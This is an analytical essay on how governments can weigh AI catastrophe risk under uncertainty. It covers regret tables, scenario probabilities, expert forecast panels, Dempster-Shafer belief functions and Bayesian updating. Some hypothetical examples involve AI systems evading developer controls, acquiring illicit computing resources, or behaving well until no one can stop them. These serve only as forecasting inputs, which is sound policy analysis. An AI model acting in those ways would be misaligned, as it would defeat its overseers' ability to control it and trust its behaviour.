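In 2003 Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND published *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, which describes how to test plans in far more futures than anyone could write out as scenarios. Analysts list the options, the results that matter and the uncertain inputs. They run each option through a computer model in hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of inputs. Then they look for the futures in which an option fails and work out what those have in common.

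The analysts compare options by regret, which is how much worse an option does in a given future than the best option for that future. Finally, they change the most promising option to fix its failures and test it again. RAND researchers later used the method with a water agency in the Inland Empire, a region east of Los Angeles. They found that the agency's plan became very expensive mainly when the climate turned drier, imported water became scarcer and less rain soaked into the ground. The agency could prepare for that combination without first agreeing on how likely it was.

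Suppose a government is preparing for an AI capability that no one has seen. It can wait, build a safeguard in stages as evidence arrives, or build the whole safeguard now. The table gives the total cost of the safeguard and any damage, in millions of dollars, with the regret in brackets. The expected cost assumes an 80% chance of slow progress, 15% of moderate progress and 5% of rapid progress.

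| Option | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress | Expected cost | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 (0) | 100 (10) | 1,000 (700) | 65 | 700 |
| Build in stages | 60 (60) | 90 (0) | 400 (100) | 81.5 | 100 |
| Build now | 300 (300) | 300 (210) | 300 (0) | 300 | 300 |

If progress is rapid, building now is cheapest, at $300 million, so a government that waited and paid $1 billion would have a regret of $700 million. Waiting has the lowest expected cost, but building in stages has the smallest maximum regret. An official who wanted only to minimize the largest possible bill would build now.

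If the probabilities are right, waiting has the lowest expected cost. But the official may doubt the 5% for rapid progress. If the relative probabilities of the other two futures stay the same, building in stages has the lowest expected cost for any probability of rapid progress between 7.5% and 70%. The official therefore doesn't need to settle whether that probability is 10% or 50% to choose building in stages. The 7.5% and 70% limits are break-even probabilities, like those in early health technology assessment.

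When officials choose the option with the smallest worst regret, adding an option nobody wants can change the result. Suppose an adviser adds an international programme that would cost this government $600 million if progress is slow or moderate, but only $50 million if it is rapid, because alarmed allies would pay most of the bill. The best possible result under rapid progress is now $50 million, so the worst regret from building in stages rises to $350 million. Building now still has a worst regret of $300 million and becomes the choice, even though the new programme, at $600 million, is much worse than either. The rule also ignores probability, so following it would mean paying for the staged safeguard even if rapid progress had a one-in-a-billion chance. Regret is more useful for showing officials what they would give up under each option than for making the decision.

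The method also requires a model. If that model leaves out the way AI would actually cause harm, none of its thousands of runs will show it. A water agency knows roughly how rain becomes tap water, but nobody has a comparable model of an AI system escaping human control.

### The dispute over probabilities

Climate scientists had the best-known argument about whether scenarios should have probabilities. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions and declined to rank them by likelihood. A year later it used them to project warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C by 2100. The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* that policymakers need to know how likely the dangerous outcomes are, and that they will guess if experts don't tell them. For example, someone who assumes every temperature in the range is equally likely will conclude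 that warming has a 52% chance of exceeding 3.5°C. That figure is much too high if most of the plausible futures are near the bottom of the range. Schneider preferred the subjective probabilities of people who had studied the question to such guesses.

Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, who helped write the scenarios, replied in the same journal. They argued that natural scientists can estimate probabilities from repeated measurements, but that future emissions depend on choices people have yet to make. A scenario describes what would follow if society took a certain path. They also feared that probabilities would hide the uncertainty behind expert opinion that had little basis.

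Their argument is strongest when the person using the scenarios controls the choice. A government deciding whether to tax carbon should not treat its own tax as a random event. But the UK government can't decide how fast American and Chinese companies improve AI, so it needs some idea of how likely each possibility is. Schneider was also right that people would supply their own probabilities. Many researchers and journalists treated the highest-emissions scenario in a later set of climate scenarios as the expected course, although its developers had not said it was.

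The Government Office for Science put likelihoods outside the scope of its five AI scenarios. Likelihoods would be hard to add because the office expects the real future to contain elements of all five, and probabilities add up to 100% only if the outcomes don't overlap and together cover every possibility. A planner could instead ask for the probability of a clearly defined outcome, such as AI outperforming most people at most cognitive tasks by 2030, and use the scenarios to think about what would follow.

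### Why detailed stories feel likely

People tend to find a detailed story more likely than a vague one, although every added detail is another way for it to be wrong. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this on 115 professional forecasters. They asked one group for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked the other for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. The first group's answers averaged 0.14% and the second's 0.47%. The second event can't be more likely, because whenever it happens the first happens too. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy. The invasion supplied a reason for the break in relations, which made the break easier to imagine.

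A story with ten steps, each with an 80% chance of following from the last, has only an 11% chance of coming true in full. *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a multi-step story in which AI systems take over AI research and progress accelerates. By the end of 2025, according to the RAND review, Kokotajlo had moved his estimate for the arrival of human-level AI from about 2027 to about 2030. Officials can still ask whether their plans would cope with the story's events, as long as they don't take its vividness as evidence for its dates.

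Reading several scenarios can also make each one seem more likely than it is. When Philip Tetlock had experts work through different possible futures for countries such as Canada, the probabilities they gave rose until they added up to well over 100%. The more open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters, were the most affected. Organisers can reduce this problem by collecting probabilities before anyone reads the scenarios and by checking that they add up to 100%.

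### Rating scenarios for a genetic test

Some researchers have tried to combine stories with numbers. Retèl, Joore and colleagues (2012), in *Scenario drafting to anticipate future developments in technology assessment*, studied a breast cancer test then coming into use. The test measures the activity of 70 genes in a tumour to identify the patients who would benefit most from chemotherapy. The team adapted Shell's method and wrote ten "what if" developments. At a workshop, 80 specialists voted on whether each was likely or unlikely within ten years. All the specialists expected some doctors to wait for the results of a large trial before using the test, 90% expected the test to become easier to use, and 60% expected a rival test, Oncotype DX, to win the competition.

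The team took the five developments with the most votes and turned them into three inputs for a cost-effectiveness model: how often the test fails, how often doctors ignore its result, and what share of eligible patients receive it. In the model, that share rose from 3% in 2005 to 50% in 2010 and 92% in 2020. When all three inputs changed, the cost per quality-adjusted life year fell from €1.9 million in 2005 to €22,388 in 2010 and €7,853 in 2020. Against a threshold of €30,000, the test appeared to become good value by 2010.

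Nearly all of the improvement came from wider use. This is surprising because testing more patients would usually raise total costs and health gains together, leaving the cost per year about the same. The result may depend more on how the team translated the story into the model than on the story itself.

The vote shares are also easy to misread as probabilities. If 90 out of 100 experts each think a development has a 55% chance, the share voting "likely" will be 90%. Even if the shares were probabilities and the developments were independent, all five would happen together only about 55% of the time (1 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.75).

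A more serious problem is that choosing the most likely scenarios defeats the purpose of having several. The selection left out all three scenarios in which the 70-gene test lost ground to another test, and the model allowed for competition only by holding use to 50% in 2010. In 2018 NICE recommended Oncotype DX and two other tests but not the 70-gene test, which it judged not to be cost-effective. The voters may have been too hopeful because, as Retèl and colleagues acknowledge, most of them already used the test. One author was also an unpaid member of the supervisory board of Agendia, which makes the test.

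### Risks under slow and rapid AI progress

In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, to estimate the chance of catastrophe under slow and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. The median for a catastrophe of that size from any cause was 15% with rapid progress.

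These conditional forecasts let people find out what they disagree about. Two experts may both accept the 2% and the 10% but disagree about how fast AI will improve. Calculating an overall risk also requires a probability for each scenario. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, someone who gave rapid progress a 5% chance would put the overall risk at 2.4%, and someone who gave it a 50% chance would put it at 6%.

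An earlier survey asked the panel's experts what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of AI at the end of 2030, and the average answer was 23%. The institute reported this as the average expert giving rapid progress a 23% chance. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) explains the difference between an expected share and a probability with an election forecast. A candidate whom forecasters expect to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning. The institute corrected its wording, but the 23% is still not the missing probability and cannot be multiplied by the 10%.

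The critique's main objection is that even the slow scenario involves a lot of progress. In the version the panel saw in 2025, AI in 2030 could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots could load a dishwasher in some homes. By February 2026, according to the Government Office for Science, leading models could already complete 12-hour software tasks about half the time. So the 2% is not an estimate of the risk if AI stops improving. One of the survey's authors replied that panel members only had to pick the closest match, so "slow" also covered anything slower. That works for asking which scenario will happen, but it leaves unclear what an expert imagined when estimating the risk in a slow world.

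It will also be impossible to grade all the forecasts, because only one of the scenarios can happen. The median expert expects Americans to report $46 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2031 if progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. If progress is rapid, nobody will learn whether $46 billion was a good estimate.

Faster progress doesn't necessarily cause the difference between 2% and 10%, since a world with rapid progress might also have fiercer competition between companies or weaker regulation. Slowing AI down would also give up benefits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. If that gap lasted for 50 years, rapid progress would save about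 57 million lives. An extra 8% risk of losing at least 800 million people amounts to at least 64 million expected deaths. This comparison is very rough and leaves out every other benefit and any catastrophe that kills more than 800 million people, but the two totals are close enough that we can't tell from the risk figures alone which future is better.

A government also needs to know what its actions would change. The RAND review recommends asking how a forecast would change under different policies or investments. For example, a panel could estimate the risk under rapid progress with and without mandatory testing before release. These estimates would fill in a regret table, which answers to the current questions about slow and rapid progress can't do.

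### Preparing for an AI crisis

The RAND review, published in April 2026, recommends that governments plan for AI as military planners do for a war over Taiwan, without first agreeing on how likely it is. It separates investments that would be useful in almost any future, such as technical expertise in government and the ability to evaluate models, from policies that make sense only on one timeline, such as strict near-term safety rules, which depend on advanced AI arriving soon. Governments should base security measures on what AI systems can do before release, but can adjust labour policy as the effects on jobs appear, if they have already built the necessary programmes.

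The review acknowledges that preparing for speculative dangers takes resources from other problems, and that people could justify almost any precaution by pointing to a possible catastrophe. It also concedes that if the shortest timelines are right, many of the preparations it recommends would not be ready in time.

Mengesha and colleagues try to work out which preparations a government should make first. They borrow capability-based planning from defence, where "capability" means something a government can do, such as shutting down a dangerous AI system, rather than something the AI can do. They consider four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each kind, they pick three yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone intended the harm, and look for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations of answers. If several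 scenarios fit a combination, they use the most severe.

They then rated each government capability in each scenario on whether it would be relevant, whether a competent government could use it in time without preparation, and whether there is a substitute. They also rated how effective it would be and how much harm it might do to others. A government can apply different decision rules to the same ratings. One rule counts the scenarios in which a capability helps without causing serious harm, which the team calls "no-regret" (different from the regret in the table). Another counts only the scenarios in which the capability would stop the crisis.

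In the pilot, the abilities to mobilise institutions and to act jointly with other countries ranked highest under most of the rules. If that result holds, a government could start building both before its officials agree about risk. But when only decisive capabilities counted, containing an AI system already in use ranked first, qualifying in 32% of scenarios, while mobilising institutions qualified in 4%. Loss-of-control scenarios required up to 12 of the 13 capabilities the team rated, so a government that had built only half of them might still be unable to respond.

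These results are very preliminary. The team rated only 13 of its 65 capabilities, and no more than two people rated each one. The full exercise would need several raters for each of 1,820 combinations (65 capabilities × 28 scenarios). The method also relies on implicit probabilities, because counting scenarios gives each the same weight. Whoever chooses the list therefore influences the answer. Of the 15 scenarios that the US government once used for emergency planning, 12 involved terrorism, so a capability useful only against terrorists would have appeared to help in 80% of futures. Mengesha and colleagues admit that leaving out weights is not neutral, and try to limit the bias by choosing their questions before they collect the scenarios.

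### Whether scenarios improve decisions

There is much more evidence that organisations use scenarios than that they make better decisions as a result. The Government Office for Science, for example, reports wide use and regular demand across government. In a series of exercises that RAND ran in 2024, participants' recommendations varied greatly with how they defined human-level AI and how much time they thought they had. This shows that a scenario's assumptions affect people's advice, and that a badly chosen scenario could mislead them.

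In the most relevant experiment, Min Gong, Robert Lempert and colleagues (2017) asked people to choose a plan for managing a fishery under uncertainty. Some saw the possible results presented as scenarios, others as forecasts. Both groups explored the options in much the same way, but the scenario group significantly more often chose plans that did well across the whole range of futures, apparently because they paid more attention to the worst cases. This is good evidence that scenarios lead people to more robust choices, but whether those choices are better depends on how likely the worst cases are. In the government's table, the robust choice costs $60 million more than waiting if progress is slow, and saves $600 million if it is rapid.

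## The case against a single probability

An official who has worked through the scenarios will still want a probability, because whether a robust plan is worth its extra cost depends on how likely the bad futures are. Experts usually give a single percentage. Critics object that it is only a guess, that it hides how little the expert knows, or that no evidence available today could show whether it is right.

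### A guess as grounds for a law

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people are too trusting of probabilities about AI. They give the example that if two computer scientists announced an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years, nobody would act before seeing the evidence. Most of the probabilities people see come from some method, such as an insurer's tables, so a percentage sounds better founded than the same opinion in words.

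A probability can rest on a record of similar cases or on a theory that implies the number. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction by AI has no such record. Their example of a theory is from a Sherlock Holmes story, in which Holmes deduces that a suspect is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel. The only thing left to chance is which bust contains it, so Holmes can put the chance of catching the man at exactly two-thirds.

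Analysts of advanced AI have no complete list of possible catastrophes. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that people make this worse by expecting future disasters to resemble past ones, and proposes filling in the list by systematically generating and refining catastrophic scenarios. Until someone does, an estimate of total risk that covers only the listed catastrophes will leave out an unknown amount.

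A forecaster without a record or a theory has only judgement to rely on. In a 2022 tournament on extinction risks, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' reasons and found speculation that anyone might offer, such as the idea that an AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

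Narayanan and Kapoor don't mind if a company acts on guessed probabilities. But they argue that a government owes its citizens a justification, and may not restrict people's freedom because of a disputed belief that a reasonable person could reject. This matters most when the burdens are heavy and fall unevenly. A ban on releasing models that anyone can download would hurt the companies and researchers who rely on them, and telling them that forecasters think the risk is 10% doesn't explain why they should make the sacrifice. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

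Defenders of forecasting reply that "negligible" is also an estimate, but a vaguer one. One reader may take it to mean one in a thousand, while another takes it to mean one in a billion. Richards Heuer of the CIA asked 23 NATO officers what percentages they attached to phrases of this kind, and they gave very different answers for the same phrases.

People also misread numbers. Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor, who would reserve "optimist" for a figure about a thousand times lower, cite this as evidence that putting numbers on vague fears doesn't help, since listeners turn the numbers back into vague fears. But without the 15%, they and Khan could all have called themselves optimists without noticing that they disagreed.

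Numbers also let other people check whether someone's opinions are consistent. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk of extinction by AI at one in a million and the chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day at 1%. The sceptic also says that such an attack would raise the risk of extinction to one in a thousand. The possibility of an attack alone then adds 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, to the risk of extinction, which is ten times the sceptic's total. At least one of the three numbers has to change. If the sceptic had only called each of the three "unlikely", the contradiction might have gone unnoticed.

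Publishing a probability also makes forecasters accountable. In December 2021 the forecasting platform Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. Its users' combined forecast was 34% on 15 December, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, 13 days before the invasion. During the same weeks, people following the news read that Russia probably wouldn't invade, that an invasion was a "distinct possibility", and that there would be no invasion. Anyone can now score the percentages against what happened. Nobody can score a forecast of extinction that way, and skill at forecasting wars may not carry over to rarer events. But if the pace of AI progress keeps surprising someone, we have reason to doubt their reassurances about where it will lead.

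Declining to act also implies a probability. A government that cares only about expected costs and refuses to buy a safeguard is acting as if the probability of harm were below the break-even value, even if no one there has written down a figure. A reader's comment raises this point against Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, in which they reject restrictions on AI development and say that restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction. The reader asks how anyone can be confident of that if forecasts are so unreliable, and wants policies that do good whether the risk is negligible or high.

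Narayanan and Kapoor hold that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom. This is a claim about politics rather than probability, and it is most convincing for expensive measures whose costs fall on a few people. But it gives too little weight to the potential victims. A government that permits a dangerous release exposes people who never agreed to the risk and could reasonably disagree that the release is safe. The argument shows that a bare percentage is a poor reason for coercion, but officials can ask for the reasons behind it too. Narayanan and Kapoor praise the 2022 tournament for publishing both.

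According to another comment on the essay, even an accurate probability would be ambiguous. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for the Earth and governments were certain to deflect it, the chance of extinction would be close to zero, but that would be no reason to cancel the deflection. Astronomers can avoid the ambiguity by estimating what the risk would be if people did nothing. Nobody can do this for AI, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of ordinary product development. So a forecaster who puts the risk at 1% may mean that AI is fairly safe, or that people will work hard to make it safe.

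### Separating evidence from ignorance

Andrew Lohn's objection is that a single number mixes what an expert knows with what the expert doesn't know. Lohn writes the die with one visible star, two visible blanks and three hidden faces as a triplet of [for, against, ignorance], which for a star is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is the first entry, and Plausibility is 1 minus the second, or 4/6. To get a probability, Lohn leaves out the ignorance:

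for / (for + against) = (1/6) / (1/6 + 2/6) = 1/3

This assumes that the hidden faces resemble the visible ones. Someone who thought each hidden face was equally likely to be a star or a blank would get 1/6 + 1/4 = 5/12.

The method comes from evidence theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. In its best-known example, a witness who is 80% reliable accuses someone of murder, and the testimony supports guilt to a degree of 0.8. The other 0.2 isn't evidence of innocence, because an unreliable witness may still have named the right person. The triplet is [0.8, 0, 0.2], and the Plausibility of guilt is 1.

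A 25% probability of extinction from AI could come from very different states of knowledge. The formula gives 25% both for an expert with the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0], who has all the relevant information and thinks extinction is unlikely, and for one with [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], who has almost no information and can rule out almost nothing.

Lohn applies the same arithmetic to the study in which a "sceptical" group put the risk of extinction at 0.001 and a "concerned" group put it at 0.25. These triplets would produce those probabilities:

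| Group | For | Against | Ignorance | Probability | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.5005 |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.25 | 0.0005 | 0.9985 |

On these figures the groups would agree about the strength of the evidence for extinction. They would disagree about the evidence against it and about how much they don't know. But nobody asked either group for a triplet, and their reasons suggest that they disagreed about the evidence for extinction too. The concerned group was impressed that more intelligent species had wiped out less intelligent ones, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow. Lohn infers that their Beliefs would differ.

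A triplet also doesn't determine a probability until someone decides what to do with the ignorance, and the probabilities in the table depend heavily on leaving it out. If we split it evenly between extinction and survival instead, the sceptics' probability rises from 0.001 to 0.25 and the concerned group's from 0.25 to 0.5.

Lohn recommends that officials keep asking experts for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

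### Combining two triplets

Suppose two experts are 15% and 20% confident that there will be a catastrophe, and confident to the extent of 85% and 80% that there won't. An analyst who considers each of them only 30% reliable multiplies these figures by 0.3 and assigns the remaining 0.7 to ignorance. This gives [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] for the first expert and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7] for the second. The analyst then multiplies each entry in one triplet by each entry in the other:

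| | Second expert: for (0.06) | Second expert: against (0.24) | Second expert: ignorance (0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First expert: for (0.045)** | 0.0027, for | 0.0108, conflict | 0.0315, for |
| **First expert: against (0.255)** | 0.0153, conflict | 0.0612, against | 0.1785, against |
| **First expert: ignorance (0.7)** | 0.0420, for | 0.1680, against | 0.4900, ignorance |

When one expert has evidence and the other is ignorant, the combined result keeps the evidence. The products for a catastrophe add up to 0.0762, those against it add up to 0.4077, and ignorance accounts for 0.49. The remaining 0.0261 is conflict, which comes from pairing one expert's evidence for a catastrophe with the other's evidence against it.

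Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the remaining values by 1 − 0.0261 so that the triplet adds up to 1 again. This gives [0.078, 0.419, 0.503], with a Plausibility of 0.58. Yager's rule instead adds the conflict to the ignorance, which gives [0.076, 0.408, 0.516] and a Plausibility of 0.59. Under both rules the combined Belief is higher than either expert's own, because the rules treat the experts' evidence as separate.

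The rules barely differ here because the conflict is small. If the analyst trusts both experts completely, the triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0], and the conflict rises to 0.29. Dempster's rule then gives 0.042 for both Belief and Plausibility, while Yager's gives a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32. If the analyst instead treats the remaining 85% and 80% as ignorance, both rules give a Belief of 0.32 and a Plausibility of 1. So if the experts state only "15%" and "20%", the combined Belief can be anything from 0.03 to 0.32, depending on what the analyst thinks they meant. Asking the experts for full triplets would remove some of this ambiguity, but the analyst would still have to judge how reliable the experts are.

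Both rules require independent evidence. For two experts who have read the same articles, Lohn instead suggests logarithmic pooling. The analyst multiplies the matching entries of the two triplets, takes the square root of each product and rescales the results to add up to 1. This gives [0.052, 0.248, 0.7], with a Belief between those of the two experts.

Logarithmic pooling is attractive for ordinary probabilities partly because it is externally Bayesian. Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986), in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, explain that pooling the opinions and then updating on new evidence gives the same result as updating each opinion and then pooling. The geometric mean of odds has this property. Lohn says the property means that the order of combining the experts doesn't matter, but that is a different claim and isn't generally true. If an analyst pools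 A with B and then pools the result with C, giving equal weight each time, C gets half the total weight.

### Two doctors, a sandwich and a jailer

Dempster's rule can produce absurd results when experts disagree strongly. Sentz and Ferson (2002), in *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, repeat an example by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. One doctor gives a patient a 99% chance of meningitis and a 1% chance of a brain tumour. Another gives a 99% chance of concussion and a 1% chance of a tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis that both allow, and multiplying its two probabilities gives 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Dempster's rule discards the other 0.9999, which is conflict, and divides 0.0001 by 0.0001, which makes the tumour certain. Yager's rule gives the tumour a Belief of 0.0001 and treats the conflict as ignorance.

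The doctors are partly to blame, because each gave the other's diagnosis no chance. If each had moved one percentage point from their favourite diagnosis to the other doctor's, Dempster's rule would have put the tumour at 0.5%. Lowering the reliability assigned to each doctor, as the analyst did for the two AI experts, would also help.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl makes a more fundamental criticism in *Reasoning with Belief Functions* (1990). He interprets Belief as the probability that the evidence proves a claim, which can be much lower than the probability that the claim is true. In one of his examples, Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich and will pay Paul $1,000 if Peter guesses which. Peter guesses by tossing a fair coin, so Paul has a 50% chance of winning. But Paul's Belief in winning is zero, because neither heads nor tails guarantees a win while the filling is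 unknown. If Paul learns the filling, whether it is ham or turkey, one side of the coin guarantees a win and his Belief rises to 0.5. Someone who made decisions by Belief would therefore pay to find out the filling, even though neither answer changes the chance of winning.

In another example, the calculation shows no ignorance even though some remains. A court will convict one of three prisoners, each equally likely. The first prisoner asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will go free, and the jailer names the second. If the court will convict the third, the jailer had to name the second. If it will convict the first, the jailer could have named either of the others, and nobody knows how the jailer would choose. The probability that the first prisoner will be convicted could therefore be anything from 0 to 1/2. Dempster's rule gives exactly 1/2 for both Belief and Plausibility,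 as if everyone knew how the jailer chooses. Pearl concludes that the gap between Belief and Plausibility doesn't measure ignorance, though Lohn uses it that way.

Lohn quotes Pearl's remark that belief functions "offer a rich language for describing the evidence gathered". Pearl adds in the next sentence that the available methods for turning that evidence into decisions can't use this richness. These examples are good reasons not to make decisions by Belief alone, but much weaker reasons to reject Lohn's proposal to ask experts two more questions.

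Pearl also thinks Belief is sometimes the right quantity. A construction manager, for example, might ask for the chance that shortages will leave no alternative to a new design. Similarly, a government that accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's standard could restrict people only when the evidence left reasonable citizens no room to disagree, so it would want to know how much the evidence proves. A government trying to minimise expected losses would still need a probability.

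Lohn admits that having to choose among combination rules, which give varied and sometimes strange results, is an important shortcoming. Belief and Plausibility are also attempts to quantify the unknowable. They may be less accurate than probabilities because analysts have had less practice with them, or more accurate if it is easier to judge an expert's reliability than the expert's claim. Lohn mainly wants clearer communication, and expects that large Plausibility figures may lead to more aggressive policy. That could be a mistake, because a threat nobody has studied has no evidence against it and therefore a Plausibility of 1. A ministry that ranked threats by Plausibility would put the least studied ones first.

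### Quiet years and rival theories

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an essay from February 2026, calls a probability canonical if all reasonable scientific frameworks give about the same value based on the available evidence. The essay accepts that some events nobody has observed, such as an extinction-level asteroid impact, have canonical probabilities. Astronomers agree about how asteroids move, but people disagree about how AI might cause a catastrophe.

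Bayes' rule shows why this matters. When you compare two theories, your new odds are your old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the evidence is under one theory divided by how probable it is under the other. Suppose one theory, Danger, gives a 40% chance of catastrophe once AI can run its own research, while another, Calm, gives 1%. Both expect little trouble before then. Ten years without a catastrophe have a probability of 99.5% under Danger and 99.9% under Calm. An optimist who starts by giving Danger a 10% chance would update like this:

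(0.1 / 0.9) × (0.995 / 0.999) = 0.1107, which is a probability of 9.96%

After ten uneventful years, the optimist's credence that the risk is 40% rather than 1% has fallen from 10% to 9.96%, and the pessimist's from 90% to 89.96%. The optimist's overall estimate of the risk is 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 1% = 4.9% and the pessimist's is 36.1%, both unchanged to one decimal place. The likelihood ratio was almost 1, so the estimates depend on where each person started. The essay concludes that such estimates measure people's frameworks rather than the world.

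Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, rejects the argument that risk estimates based on the historical record are biased because humanity has survived. If Thomas is right, years without a catastrophe count as evidence in the normal way, but they are still very weak evidence if both theories predicted them.

### Whether rival theories predict the same warning signs

Each theory also predicts events other than the catastrophe. Suppose the chance each year of a serious incident in which an AI system evades its developer's controls is 60% under Danger and 20% under Calm. A year with an incident has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 / 0.2 = 3, and a year without one has a ratio of 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. If four years out of five have incidents, and the years are independent, the combined ratio is 3⁴ × 0.5 = 40.5.

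| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Optimist's estimate of the risk | Pessimist's estimate of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 | 4.9% | 36.1% |
| Ten years without a catastrophe | 0.996 | 4.9% | 36.1% |
| Incidents in four years out of five | 40.5 | 32.9% | 39.9% |
| No incidents in five years | 0.031 | 1.1% | 9.6% |

Five years of watching for incidents narrows a gap of 31 percentage points to 7 or 8.5. The essay accepts this and proposes instead that rival camps agree in advance on a precursor, such as an AI system acquiring $100 million of illicit computing resources on its own, and on what observing it would mean. The argument therefore depends on whether rival theories of AI risk predict the same warning signs.

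A commenter on the essay argued that the two theories, Danger and Calm, can be tested against evidence we already have. People who argue about AI risk rely on broader views about algorithms, economics and politics, and those views have many consequences that anyone can check today. The author replied that more data doesn't help if both theories fit it perfectly. But a theory can fit the record after the fact without having predicted it. If an event had a 60% chance under Danger and a 20% chance under Calm, and it then happened, the evidence favours Danger by three to one, even if Calm's supporters can explain it afterwards.

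Some theories do predict the same signs. A pessimist may hold that a dangerous AI would behave well until nobody could stop it. That theory predicts few incidents, as Calm does, so counting incidents can't distinguish between the two. The essay's argument is strong against estimates based on that theory and much weaker against estimates based on a theory in which small failures come before large ones. A pessimist who finds both theories plausible would become less worried after five quiet years, though by less than the table suggests.

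The essay's claim that new evidence may push the camps further apart depends on the camps reading the same event in opposite ways. If a new model discovers a large number of software flaws, one camp may see proof that AI is outrunning human control, while the other sees a warning that will prompt governments to regulate. Both readings could be sincere, but other people can check their consequences. Suppose the optimists put the risk at 1%, give such an event a 20% chance, and say it would lower the risk to 0.5%. To be consistent, they must also say that the risk will rise to 1.125% if the event doesn't happen, because 0.2 × 0.5% + 0.8 × 1.125% = 1%. They have also predicted that governments will respond to the event, and everyone can see whether that happens.

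Defining existential catastrophe is a separate difficulty. A common definition is the permanent loss of humanity's potential, but humanity might always recover later, so no finite period of observation can confirm that the loss is permanent. The essay uses the theory of computation to show that any test that gives an answer in finite time must misclassify some possible futures. This is a good reason to ask forecasters about something they can judge instead, such as whether more than a tenth of humanity will have died by a certain date.

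Camps rarely write down how likely each warning sign would be if their theory were true, so real values for the likelihood ratios in the example are hard to obtain. Until someone supplies them, the essay is roughly right that the evidence limits the risk to a range, here 1% to 40%, without showing where in that range it lies. Econometricians call this partial identification.

### Probability intervals

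When people give different probabilities, an analyst can report the range instead of a single number. Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling*, describe a method in which one person's 20% and another's 40% become a group opinion of 20% to 40%. They also survey several kinds of averaging and conclude that no way of pooling opinions works for every purpose.

Sentz and Ferson explain why an interval can represent what someone knows more accurately than a single number. Suppose an engineer knows that one of three components caused a failure and gives component A a 30% chance, but knows nothing about B and C. An analyst who needs exact probabilities might give B and C 35% each, but the engineer's knowledge supports only a range of 0 to 70% for each.

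Intervals are also easier to update sensibly than Belief and Plausibility. The analyst applies Bayes' rule to every probability in the range and reports the new range. In the jailer example, this gives 0 to 1/2, which correctly preserves the ignorance about the jailer. For the optimist and the pessimist, the range stays at about 5% to 36% after ten quiet years but narrows to 33% to 40% after four years with incidents. However, the ranges are often wide, and Pearl, who also objects to the false precision of Dempster's rule, finds that they tend to be too broad to be informative.

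An interval that covers every expert's answer is also very sensitive to extreme opinions. Adding another expert can widen it but never narrow it, and two unreasonable answers can stretch it from 0 to 100%. Dropping the highest and lowest answers helps, but may exclude the one person who has noticed something the others missed. Intervals also make forecasters harder to hold accountable, because no outcome can prove a forecaster wrong if they always answer "0 to 100%".

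For a decision, what matters is whether the break-even probability falls inside the interval. The five hypothetical experts' answers ran from 0.1% to 30%. If a perfect safeguard against a $10 billion loss costs $5 million, the break-even probability is 0.05%, and even the most optimistic expert's estimate justifies buying it. If it costs $4 billion, the break-even is 40% and nobody's estimate does. An official can make either decision without settling the experts' dispute, and each form of answer allows something different:

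| Form of answer | What an official can do with it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Single probability | Compare it with a break-even probability, rank threats, and grade the forecaster later | How much evidence there is |
| Belief and Plausibility | See whether a worry comes from evidence or from ignorance, and decide what to investigate | The expected loss |
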